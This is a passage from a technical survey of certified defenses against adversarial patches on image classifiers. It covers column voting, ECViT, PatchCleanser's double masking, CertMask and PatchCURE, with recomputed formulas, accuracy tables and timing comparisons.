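
of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. With s = 1 this is the original Δ.

The appendix by Salman and colleagues gives a different formula, ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which omits the column width b. This can't be right, since a wider column is easier for a patch to touch. At s = 1, the formula gives 32 for a 32-pixel patch, while the same paper's unstrided rule gives 50 with 19-pixel columns. It looks like a misprint, with s in place of b in the numerator.

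The published experiments seem to have used the correct count, not the printed formula. With 19-pixel columns and a stride of 10, direct counting gives Δ = 5, 5 and 6 for patches of 1, 2 and 3% of the image (23, 32 and 39 pixels wide), while the printed formula gives 4, 5 and 5. Under the formula, certified accuracy would be the same at 2 and 3%. Instead, ViT-Base certifies 36.9% of images at both 1 and 2%, and 31.4% at 3%. The other five networks show the same pattern.

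Anyone who implements the defense from the printed formula could still issue false certificates. The two formulas happen to agree for a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel columns and a stride of 10. With 37-pixel columns, the printed formula gives 5 votes, but the patch can reach 7. The formula for blocks has the same error, with worse consequences because the count is squared. For 75-pixel blocks at a stride of 10, a 32-pixel patch can reach 11² = 121 votes, but the printed formula gives 25.

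### Why certified accuracy rises and falls with the stride

Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy sometimes rises as the stride grows, even though there are fewer votes. They don't explain this in detail, but the rounding in Δ accounts for most of it.

The certificate requires a lead of more than 2Δ votes, so an image is harder to certify when this lead is a larger share of the total. The table gives the smallest sufficient lead as a share of the total for ViT-Base with 19-pixel columns, taking the number of votes as 224/s.

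| Stride | Patch size | Δ | Smallest sufficient lead | Share of votes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 41 | 83 | 37% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 101 | 45% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 3% | 57 | 115 | 51% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 9 | 19 | 42% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 10 | 21 | 47% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 3% | 12 | 25 | 56% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 5 | 11 | 49% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 5 | 11 | 49% | 36.9% |
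| 10 | 3% | 6 | 13 | 58% | 31.4% |

Across all nine rows, certified accuracy falls as the required share rises. For a given required share, the stride seems to make little difference.

For a 32-pixel patch, a stride of 10 works well because m + b − 1 is 50, a multiple of 10, so rounding up doesn't increase Δ. The small drop from 38.3% to 36.9% comes mostly from having fewer votes, since the lead has to exceed 2Δ by at least one vote and one vote is now a larger share of the total. A stride of 8 should do worse, even though it leaves more votes, because Δ = ⌈50/8⌉ = 7 and the winner needs a lead of 15 out of 28 votes, or 54%.

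The rounding also makes the certificate less useful against small patches. At a stride of 10, every patch from 23 to 32 pixels wide can reach five votes in the worst case, so the certificate is no stronger against a 23-pixel patch than against a 32-pixel one. At the 1% patch size, the stride lowers certified accuracy by almost 7 points. The unstrided vote suits any patch size, but a defender who uses a stride has to choose it and the column width to fit the patch size that matters most.

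The same arithmetic explains why Salman and colleagues, who tried every stride from 1 to 20 with 75-pixel blocks, found that 18 did about as well as 1. A 32-pixel patch reaches blocks that start within a 106-pixel range along each axis. At a stride of 18, that range holds at most six starting positions, which together represent 108 pixels, only slightly more than 106. At a stride of 20, it can still hold six, but they represent 120 pixels, and the share of the votes that the patch can reach rises from 22% at stride 1 to 29%.

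Their speed figures for blocks seem to contain an error. They report that a ViT-Small voting over 75-pixel blocks at a stride of 10 is only 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. But the stride applies both horizontally and vertically, which leaves about 22 × 22, or roughly 500, blocks. An ordinary ViT-Small takes 0.4 seconds to process 1,024 images, and they report that dropping tokens at this block size makes it 4.85 times faster. One pass should therefore take about 0.08 seconds and the full vote about 41 seconds, some 60 times slower than ResNet-50. The published 2.8 matches about 22 passes, which is the number needed for columns at this stride. By the corrected figure, strided blocks are slower than an unstrided vote over columns with the same network, which takes 14.0 seconds.

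### What the faster vote costs in accuracy

The next table compares ViT-Base at several settings with undefended networks. Times are for 1,024 ImageNet images on the same A100 and exclude data loading. Certified accuracy is for a 2% patch.

| Model | Time | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 0.67 s | 76.1% | none |
| ViT-Base, undefended | 0.95 s | 81.7% | none |
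| ResNet-50, 19-pixel columns | 149.5 s | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-Base, 19-pixel columns | 31.5 s | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViT-Base, 19-pixel columns, stride 5 | 6.3 s | 69.0% | 37.7% |
| ViT-Base, 19-pixel columns, stride 10 | 3.2 s | 68.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT-Base, 37-pixel columns, stride 10 | 5.9 s | 72.6% | 36.1% |

A stride of 10 makes the vote ten times faster and lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point and certified accuracy by 1.4 points. This is a very good trade if the 2% patch is the main concern. The times at strides 5 and 10 are exactly a fifth and a tenth of the unstrided time, so they too look calculated rather than separately measured.

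The defended ViT-Base is nearly five times slower than ResNet-50 and 3.3 times slower than the same transformer without a defense. In the published version of their paper, Salman and colleagues describe their models as "slightly slower" than standard ones. Whether the slowdown is slight depends on the application, but it is far smaller than the two orders of magnitude that derandomized smoothing used to add. The 37-pixel setting may be the better choice for many users, because it raises clean accuracy by 4.3 points, lowers certified accuracy by less than one point, and still takes under six seconds.

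### Several bands in one pass

In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) keep all 224 votes and classify many of them together. Their model, ECViT, divides the image into adjacent bands (the same thing as column ablations) and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own band. They call this isolated band unit self-attention.

With 19-pixel bands, the model classifies the twelve bands that start at pixels 1, 20, 39 and so on in the first pass. The second pass shifts every band by one pixel. After 19 passes the model has classified a band from every starting pixel, so the number of passes falls from the width of the image in pixels to the width of a band. The number of votes is the same as in an ordinary vote over columns, and Δ is still 50 for a 32-pixel patch.

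The certificate depends on keeping tokens from attending across bands. Otherwise, a patch in one band could change all twelve votes in that pass. As before, embedding also needs care because the edges of the bands rarely line up with the 16-pixel squares. Two neighboring bands often share a column of squares, and each band needs its own copy of that column with the other band's pixels set to 0.

Chen and colleagues report that 1,024 images take 16.6 seconds with 19-pixel bands, 22.7 seconds with 25-pixel bands and 40.5 seconds with 37-pixel bands. Their own smoothed ViT-Base, which processes every token, takes 136.8 seconds, so the speed-up is 3.4 to 8.2 times. This is smaller than the reduction in passes (almost twelvefold for 19-pixel bands) because a pass over many bands takes 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one. With the widest bands and a special training procedure, ECViT has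 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy at 2%.

Grouping the bands probably saves little computation beyond what dropping tokens already saves. The model still has to process about 30 tokens for each of 224 bands, whether it processes the bands one at a time or twelve at a time. Grouping may use more of the GPU when there are few images to classify, but neither paper reports times for a single image.

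Combining isolated bands with a stride would save much more computation. At the extreme, the bands would be the fourteen columns of the token grid, each 16 pixels wide, with a stride of 16. Together they contain each of the 196 tokens exactly once, so a single pass produces all fourteen votes with about as much computation as an ordinary prediction, and no square is partly hidden. A 32-pixel patch can affect up to three votes, so the winning class needs a lead of seven, or 50% of the votes. Judging by the results for ViT-Base with 19-pixel columns, this setting would certify roughly a third of ImageNet images, and perhaps fewer because the columns are narrower. Neither group lists results for it.

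### Timings from different laboratories

At 19 pixels, ECViT's 16.6 seconds can't be compared directly with the 31.5 seconds that Salman and colleagues report for ViT-Base with dropped tokens. Salman and colleagues used an A100 and left out data loading and the transfer of images to the GPU. Chen and colleagues include data pre-processing in their times, and the only hardware they name is the older V100, on which they trained their models.

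Both groups also report times for the same basic job, 224 full passes over 1,024 images, which shows how much their set-ups differ. Salman and colleagues' transformer times for this job are 224 times their figures for an ordinary pass.

| Network | Salman and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 149.5 s | 69.0 s |
| ViT-Small | about 90 s | 87.1 s |
| ViT-Base | about 213 s | 136.8 s |

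Chen and colleagues report runs that are more than twice as fast with ResNet-50 and 1.6 times as fast with ViT-Base, but hardly faster with ViT-Small. They used an older GPU and timed more steps, which should have made their runs slower, so other things must differ too, perhaps numerical precision or software. Because the ratio changes between networks, no single correction factor can make the two sets of times comparable.

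Even times within one table can come from different sources. Salman and colleagues list 8.6 seconds for BagCert, but they had no code for it and copied its figures from the original paper. They list 3.05 seconds for PatchGuard at all three mask sizes, and the same time for Clipped BagNet, another defense that relies on small local views. They may have timed only the network that these two defenses share, so it is unclear whether PatchGuard is as fast as ViT-Base at a stride of 10.

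Speed-ups measured within one laboratory are safer to compare. With 19-pixel columns, dropping tokens made ViT-Base 6.8 times faster than processing all of them, and isolated bands made it 8.2 times faster. With 37-pixel columns, the speed-ups were 3.6 and 3.4 times. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favor either method.

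## Recovering the label with two rounds of masking

In a vote over 19-pixel columns, the base classifier receives about 8% of the image at a time, whereas PatchCleanser masks about 8% at a time. Most of the masked copies still show some of the patch, so PatchCleanser masks the suspicious ones a second time to find a reliable label.

### The algorithm

The defense works with any classifier, but it needs a covering mask set, which is a set of masks such that, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask covers the whole patch. The defense has five steps.

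1. Apply each mask to the image on its own and classify every copy.
2. If all copies get the same label, return it.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label. Every copy with a different label is a dissenter.
4. Take each dissenter in turn. Add every mask in the set to it, on top of the mask it already has, and classify the results. If they all get the dissenter's own label, return that label.
5. If no dissenter passes this test, return the most common label from step 3.

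With a set of 36 masks, the defense makes 36 masked copies of a photograph of a dog. If the photograph has not been attacked, the classifier usually labels all 36 copies "dog", and the defense stops at step 2.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier output "cat" whenever the patch is visible. One mask hides the patch, so 35 copies get the label "cat" and one, the dissenter, gets "dog". The dissenter's mask already hides the patch, so a second mask only covers a little more of a clean picture. All the twice-masked copies therefore get the label "dog", and the defense returns it.

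A cleverer attacker might design the patch so that a few copies get the label "fox", hoping the defense will trust one of them. But the patch is still visible in each "fox" copy, and one of the second masks will hide it. The copy with both masks then gets the label "dog", so the "fox" copy fails the test.

The defense can fail if the classifier mislabels an image with two masks. Suppose one mask hides the patch, another hides the dog's head, and the classifier answers "wolf". The "dog" copy then fails its test, no other copy passes, and the defense returns "cat". The defense can also mislabel a clean image. If one mask hides the dog entirely, and the classifier labels that copy "sofa" wherever the second mask goes, the defense returns "sofa" even though the other 35 copies had the right label. This should be rare, because the classifier has to give the same wrong label under every second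 mask.

### Why no patch can change a certified label

To certify a clean image x with true label y, the defender checks that the classifier f gives the label y under every pair of masks from the set, including pairs that use the same mask twice. *PatchCleanser* calls this property two-mask correctness. Writing x ⊙ m for the image x with mask m applied, the condition is

f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all masks m₁ and m₂ in the set.

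Let x′ be any patched version of x, and let m* be a mask that covers the patch. Since x and x′ differ only under m*, x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*. Any copy of x′ masked with m*, with or without another mask, therefore gets the label y. The defense can return a label at three points, and it returns y at each.

- **All first-round copies agree.** One of them has m* on it and gets the label y, so the shared label is y.
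- **A dissenter passes its test.** One of its second-round copies has m* on it and gets the label y. All the second-round copies agree, so the dissenter's label is y.
- **No dissenter passes.** If the most common label were wrong, the copy with m* would be a dissenter with the label y. All its second-round copies also have m* on them, so it would have passed. The most common label must therefore be y.

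The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, only on the labels it gives to masked copies of the clean image.

A single round of masks cannot give this guarantee, whatever rule the defender applies to the 36 labels. Suppose the classifier labels the copy with mask A "cat" and the other 35 "dog". The image may show a cat with a patch under A, where the attacker has changed the label of every other copy. It may also show a dog with a patch under some other mask B, where the attacker has changed only the label of the copy with mask A. The classifier could label both clean images correctly under every pair of masks, and the certificate would then have to cover both. But a rule that returns the majority label is wrong about the cat, and one that returns the minority label is wrong about the dog. The second round separates the two cases because masks A and B together cover the patch in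 either image, so the classifier answers "cat" for the cat and "dog" for the dog.

### Building the mask set

The defender chooses how many masks to use, and *PatchCleanser* gives formulas for their size and spacing. Along one axis, let the image be n pixels long, the patch p pixels long and the number of masks k. A mask of length m covers the whole patch from m − p + 1 starting positions. If neighboring masks start s pixels apart, they leave no gap as long as s is no larger than this number. The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions, and k masks handle at most ks of them. The smallest suitable values are therefore

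s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

The masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, and the last one moves back to end at the edge of the image.

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride is s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first covers every patch that starts at pixels 0 to 32, the second covers those that start at 33 to 65, and the last covers those that start at 160 to 192, the final possible position. Using the same positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks. Each hides 8.2% of the image, four times the area of the patch. For about 95% of patch positions, only one mask covers the whole patch.

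There are 36 predictions with one mask and 36 × 35/2 = 630 with two different masks, since the order of the masks doesn't matter. The certificate requires all 666 to be correct. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) reran the defense in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* and reported the same total. For a 39-pixel patch, they use 69-pixel masks with six positions per axis and 100-pixel masks with three, which also match the formulas.

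With fewer masks, each one has to be larger. Two masks per axis would have to be 128 pixels wide, so each would hide a third of the image. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images with a 2% patch, *PatchCleanser* reports 82.7% clean accuracy and 44.3% certified accuracy with four masks, compared with 83.8% and 62.2% with 36. The larger set takes 672 milliseconds per image instead of 79. Using more masks mainly raises certified accuracy, because a pair of large masks can hide most of an object.

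### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table compares, in percent, the original results and the rerun, both with 36 masks, and the vote over 37-pixel columns by Salman and colleagues. The two clean-accuracy columns show the network before and after adding the defense. Where the defense's settings depend on patch size, they are for a 2% patch.

| Defense and base classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
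|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT-Base | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNetV2-50 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Rerun by Saha and colleagues, ViT-Base | not listed | 83.2 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 58.1 |
| Rerun by Saha and colleagues, ResNetV2-50 | not listed | 81.2 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| Column vote, ViT-Base | 81.7 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 |

Double masking lowers the ViT's clean accuracy by 0.9 points, while the column vote causes a drop of 8.5 points. The two transformers started from different checkpoints, which explains about 3 points of the gap between their defended accuracies but not why the column vote causes a larger drop.

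A 64-pixel mask usually leaves most of the object visible, so the most common label among the masked copies is nearly always the one the classifier would give the whole image. The defense outputs a different label only if a masked copy received that label and keeps it under all 36 second masks.

Double masking has a stricter certificate than voting in one respect, since a single wrong label among the 666 prevents certification. It still certifies far more images because the classifier makes far fewer mistakes when nearly all of the image is visible.

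Without a defense, the ViT is 2.5 points more accurate than the ResNet, but with the defense its certified accuracy at the 2% patch size is 9 points higher. Both networks were trained on images with random squares blacked out. *PatchCleanser* reports that without this training, certified accuracy is 59.4% for the ViT and 41.6% for the ResNet. The transformer thus seems to tolerate masked regions better even without this training, as Jain and colleagues found when they removed parts of images.

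PatchCleanser blacks out pixels and still processes every token, so the model's tolerance of masking doesn't depend on dropping tokens. Dropping the hidden tokens would save little time, because a 64-pixel mask completely hides at most 16 of the 196. PatchCURE, a later defense, saves computation by masking inside the network instead of in the image.

On an older GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, the undefended ViT takes 16.7 milliseconds per image, so the defense with 36 masks makes it about 40 times slower. The slowdown is close to the 33-fold slowdown of a full column vote with dropped tokens, but much larger than the 3.3-fold slowdown of the vote at a stride of 10. An attacker who cannot change the label can still slow the defense further with a patch that produces many dissenting predictions. These force many second-round tests, and the defense may need all 666 predictions instead of 36.

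The certified accuracy is also fairly close to the defense's accuracy under real attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, *PatchCleanser* reports that an attack that tried ten random locations and optimized the patch for 200 steps reduced accuracy to 0% for the undefended ViT and 69.9% for the defended one, whose certified accuracy was 63.6%. A weaker attack, with one location and 100 steps, left the defended model at 77.2%. Both attacks optimized the patch against the undefended network, so an adaptive attack could probably bring the defended model's accuracy closer to the certified figure.

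### When a mask hides the object

Certified accuracy is higher for images with large objects, but object size doesn't explain all the differences between classes. The defense certifies every test image in some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters and African hunting dogs, and only 4% in others, such as screens and Appenzellers. An Appenzeller is a Swiss mountain dog, and ImageNet has separate classes for similar breeds, so hiding the markings on its face may be enough to change the label.

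Traffic signs are an extreme case, because the class often depends on a few digits or a small symbol in the middle. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma et al., 2026) tested the defense on 2,000 German traffic signs with 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With the defense, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training labeled 96.1% of the clean signs correctly, but the certificate held for only 4.8%. For a small convolutional network, the figures were 93.8% and 1.7%.

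The four central masks caused the problem, each raising the small network's error to between 50 and 59%, while a mask at the border raised it to about 3%. The defense certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are covered. Clean accuracy stayed high because the other masks left the digits visible and the defense usually returned the majority label.

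The defense didn't help against a real attack on these networks either. A patch optimized against the undefended ResNet-50 at one random location left accuracy at 76.6% without the defense and 74.6% with it. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with the defense's masks applied, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the small network.

### Wrong sizes, other shapes and more than one patch

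The defender has to choose a patch size before building the masks, and overestimating it is fairly safe. The certificate depends only on the masks, so masks built for a 64-pixel patch certify the same images whether the real patch is 64 pixels wide or 32. By *PatchCleanser*'s figures for the ViT, overestimating the area of a 32-pixel patch by a factor of four lowers certified accuracy from 62.1% to 46.1% and hardly changes clean accuracy.

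The method can also certify some images against patches too large for any column vote. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, clean accuracy is above 80% and certified accuracy is 20.5%. The masks for this patch size are 130 pixels wide, and two of them in opposite corners hide 65% of the image. For a patch of 192 by 192 pixels, the masks leave almost nothing visible, and clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

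Underestimating the patch size invalidates the proof. In the example above, the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 apart. If the real patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32, no single mask fully covers it at four of its 192 starting positions along each axis, and an attacker who knows the defense can choose one of them. A column vote doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't need the patch size in advance.

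For patches of unknown shape, the defender can combine masks built for several rectangles. *PatchCleanser* does this for every rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image, or about 502 pixels. Six shapes are enough, ranging from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. For example, a rectangle 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so a mask built for 12 by 83 covers it. This larger mask set certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% for masks built only for a 1% square, but unlike a column vote's certificate, its certificate covers both flat and tall strips.

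Hiding two separate patches takes two masks, so each "mask" in the algorithm becomes a pair, and the certificate has to check every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues describe the same growth, with four masks at a time needed to recover the label and two to detect the attack. With 36 basic masks, the number of distinct predictions to check for each image rises from 666 to 66,711. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% squares and 63.2% for a single 2% square.

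*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the defense to images that contain several objects. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to the answers. One pass through the network gives the answers for all classes, so this adds little computation. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the defense lowers average precision, a standard score for such tasks, from 91.1% to 85.3%. The guaranteed score under attack is 44.9%.

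### CertMask and the claim that one round is enough

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the second round and covering each patch position several times in the first. They report much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, and computation that grows with the number of masks n rather than with n². Comparing the two methods on equal terms does not support either claim well.

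Their coverage condition is sound. Along one axis, a mask from x to x + M covers a patch with center C and half-width r exactly when

x + r ≤ C ≤ x + M − r.

Each mask therefore covers any patch whose center lies within an interval of length M − 2r. Lyu and colleagues lay these intervals side by side across the image, then repeat or shift the arrangement until k masks cover each position. In their main experiments k is 6, with three masks overlapping horizontally and two vertically.

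The defense classifies all the masked copies and, if they all get the same label, returns it. If the labels differ and some label appears exactly k times, the defense returns that label, assuming it comes from the k copies that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The table gives the results for ViT-Base on ImageNet.

| Patch size | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified | PatchCleanser, certified |
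|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

The proofs in *CertMask* cover only coverage and the number of masks. They don't show that the voting rule returns the correct label, and two possible attacks show why such a proof would fail. Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean dog picture correctly. If a patch changes exactly six copies to "cat", that label appears exactly k = 6 times, so CertMask returns "cat" even though all the other copies are still labeled "dog". If a patch instead leaves seven copies correct and changes all the others to "cat", no label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the majority label, which is again "cat".

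A real classifier may not be vulnerable to either patch, but a certificate has to rule out both, and the labels from clean images under one mask at a time aren't enough to do that. The earlier example of the cat and the dog also applies here, with six masks replacing each single mask.

Lyu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images for which their procedure verifies that no patch can change the prediction, but their numbers look more like the share that the classifier labels correctly under each mask on its own. For the 3% patch, using the same masks six times gives the same result as using them once, 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy. A test of single masks would behave this way, because repeating a mask cannot produce a new error. The results are also close to those for the easier task of detecting an attack. *PatchCleanser* reports certified accuracy of up to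 74.3% at the 2% patch size for Minority Reports, a defense that uses one round of masks and only raises an alarm. Most of CertMask's apparent gain probably comes from a weaker test.

The settings differ as well. Both defenses use the same types of network and the same training with random squares blacked out, but for a 2% patch CertMask uses masks 48 pixels wide and PatchCleanser uses 64. Smaller masks hide less of the object, which helps accuracy, but the defender needs many more of them. By the formula in *CertMask*, sixfold coverage takes

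⌈3 × 224/16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176

masks, and the defense classifies all of them for every image. PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions when the copies agree and at most 666 when they don't. The single round is therefore the more expensive method at the settings behind the published accuracy, and Lyu and colleagues give no measured running times.

Their claimed minimum number of masks is also too high. For a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks, their formula gives ⌈224/32⌉ = 7 masks per axis, but the six masks in the earlier example cover all 193 positions. The formula allows for patch centers up to the edge of the image, where a whole patch would not fit.

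An appendix to *PatchCleanser* had already described a linear-time method with a valid proof, called challenger masking. It has the same first round but settles disagreements in pairs. It picks one copy as the current candidate and another with a different label as the challenger, then classifies the image with both of their masks applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the method discards the candidate and the challenger takes its place. Otherwise it discards the challenger. It repeats this until only one label is left.

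If the image has two-mask correctness, the classifier gives the right label whenever one mask hides the patch, so the copy with that mask never loses a contest. Each contest removes one copy, so 36 masks require at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. This method certifies exactly the same images as double masking, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower because a copy with a wrong minority label can win without keeping that label under every second-round mask.

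## Masking inside the network to save computation

Double masking runs the whole network at least 36 times per image, even though most pixels are the same in every masked copy. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this repeated computation by running the early layers once on the unmasked image and applying the masks to their output. This would fail in an ordinary vision transformer, because a patch can affect every token after one layer of attention, and no mask could then remove its influence. PatchCURE therefore limits which tokens the early layers can combine.

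### How far a patch's influence spreads

The receptive field of an internal feature is the area of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow with depth. If every filter covers 3 by 3 cells and moves one cell at a time, a feature in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a feature in the second layer on 5 by 5. *PatchGuard* reports that the receptive field at the end of ResNet-50 is 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual 224 by 224 image.

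A patch can change a feature only if it overlaps the feature's receptive field. If the receptive fields are r pixels wide and their centers are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can change at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along that axis. This is the formula for the number of votes a patch can affect when a defense classifies every s-th column, with the receptive field in place of the column.

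ViT-SRF is a version of ViT-Base with a small receptive field (SRF). It divides the 14-by-14 grid of tokens into separate windows, and each token attends only to tokens in its own window. The rest of each layer processes tokens one at a time, so no information crosses between windows. The windows stay in the same place in every layer, so the receptive field is one window regardless of depth. If they shifted between layers, an adversarial patch's influence would spread further with each shift.

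A patch corrupts all the tokens in every window it touches. A 32-pixel patch can touch up to ⌈63/32⌉ = 2 windows along an axis where the windows are 32 pixels wide, and up to ⌈47/16⌉ = 3 where they are 16 pixels wide. The table gives the totals for the three window shapes that Xiang and colleagues tested. It also gives each network's accuracy and speed when it has no defense and all twelve layers use windows.

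| Window (rows × columns of tokens) | Receptive field, height × width | Tokens a 32-pixel patch can corrupt | Clean accuracy, undefended | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary ViT-Base) | whole image | 196 of 196 | 83.7% | 191.7 |
| 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 pixels | 56 (29%) | 79.4% | 195.2 |
| 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 | 42 (21%) | 77.4% | 190.4 |
| 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 16 (8%) | 72.7% | 166.7 |

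Windowed attention alone therefore lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 to 11.0 points. With 2 × 2 windows, the network processes the image as 49 separate squares and combines information across them only in the final average. Perhaps surprisingly, it still labels almost three quarters of the images correctly.

Small windows don't make the network faster, even though attention compares fewer pairs of tokens. Attention is a small part of the computation at this image size, and regrouping the tokens takes time. Each window also seems to need its own class token. With 49 windows, that would add 48 tokens to the usual 197, which fits the 20% rise in arithmetic operations.

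### Applying the masks at the split

PatchCURE splits the transformer after its first k attention layers. Those layers use attention within windows, and the remaining layers use ordinary attention. The defense classifies an image in three steps.

1. Run the windowed layers once on the whole image and store the resulting tokens.
2. For each mask in a covering set, set the stored tokens under the mask to zero and run the remaining layers to get a label.
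3. Apply the double-masking rules to these labels. If a second round is necessary, add the second masks to the same stored tokens.

The masks must hide whole windows. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most nine tokens directly, but other tokens in the same windows have already absorbed information from it. With 14 × 2 windows, each mask covers two of the seven windows, so six masks are enough. With 14 × 1 windows, each mask covers three of the fourteen, which gives twelve masks. With 2 × 2 windows, each mask covers a two-by-two block of the seven-by-seven grid of windows, which gives 36 masks, the same number and size as in PatchCleanser's usual setting.

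The certificate carries over from double masking. A patched image and its clean version produce the same stored tokens except in the windows that the patch touches. For the remaining layers, this is a patch attack on a 14-by-14 "image" made of tokens, and the two-round proof still applies because it doesn't require the masks to cover pixels. If the remaining layers give the correct label under every pair of token masks, no patch of the stated size can change the output. The proof allows the corrupted tokens to take any values, including ones that no real patch could produce.

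At k = 12, all the attention layers use windows and the rest of the network only averages the tokens and applies a linear classifier, so dozens of masked predictions take almost no computation. At k = 0, the defense masks the tokens before any attention, so it is PatchCleanser with masks aligned to the token grid.

### Where to split the network

The next table shows the effect of moving the split when the windows are 14 × 2. Certified accuracy here and below is for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet.

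| Windowed layers (k) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

Speed falls quickly because every layer after the split runs once per mask. For splits from layer 3 to layer 11, the published operation counts imply that these layers run about eight times per clean image: six for the first-round masks and, on average, about two for second-round tests. Moving one layer past the split lowers the speed by 43%.

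Using windows in the first six layers lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, while using them in the last six as well reduces it by another 3.5. The transformer can apparently do much of its early processing locally, as long as later layers can combine the results. With these windows, a k below 6 makes the defense much slower and hardly more accurate, so there is little reason to choose one.

Moving the split raises certified accuracy by only 3.6 points over the whole range, because the masks limit it. Two 14 × 2 masks can hide 112 of the 196 tokens, and the classifier has to be right using only the remaining tokens. At k = 0 the networks have no windowed layers, so the window shape affects only the masks. Certified accuracy is then 47.8% with 14 × 2 masks, 53.8% with 14 × 1 and 61.6% with 2 × 2. Much higher certified accuracy requires smaller windows, which means more masks and a slower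 defense unless nearly all the layers use windows.

A larger network is another way to use the extra time. ViT-Large with windows in all 24 layers has 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second, about the same as ViT-Base at k = 9. But it needs 1,203 megabytes of GPU memory, compared with 516 for ViT-Base.

### Speed and accuracy on the same GPU

Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCURE and earlier defenses on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, in batches of four images and with data loading included. The table gives accuracy in percent. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than in its original tests because the networks here were trained without additional data. The column vote is Salman and colleagues' method, ECViT is its version with isolated bands, and the last row is Levine and Feizi's original vote with a ResNet-50.

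| Defense | Clean | Certified | Images per second | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, undefended | 83.7 | none | 191.7 | 17.6 |
| PatchCURE, 14 × 2, k = 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 | 17.6 |
| PatchCURE, 14 × 1, k = 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 | 18.1 |
| PatchCURE, 2 × 2, k = 12 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158.1 | 21.1 |
| PatchCURE, 14 × 2, k = 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 | 76.3 |
| PatchCURE, 14 × 1, k = 0 | 82.5 | 53.8 | 8.3 | 217.5 |
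| PatchCURE, 2 × 2, k = 0 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 1,084 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 | 216 |
| PatchCleanser, accurate setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 | 1,205 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 | 17.5 |
| ECViT | 78.6 | 41.7 | 2.25 | 921 |
| Column vote, fast setting | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 | 63.3 |
| Column vote, accurate setting | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 | 921 |
| Original column vote | 44.4 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 921 |

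With all layers windowed, PatchCURE processes 82 to 99% as many images per second as the undefended transformer. Differences of less than 10% mean little, since the same paper lists PatchGuard at 177.4 images per second in one table and 162.9 in another. The delay is more noticeable for a single image, which takes 10.3 milliseconds with the 14 × 2 version and 7.5 without a defense.

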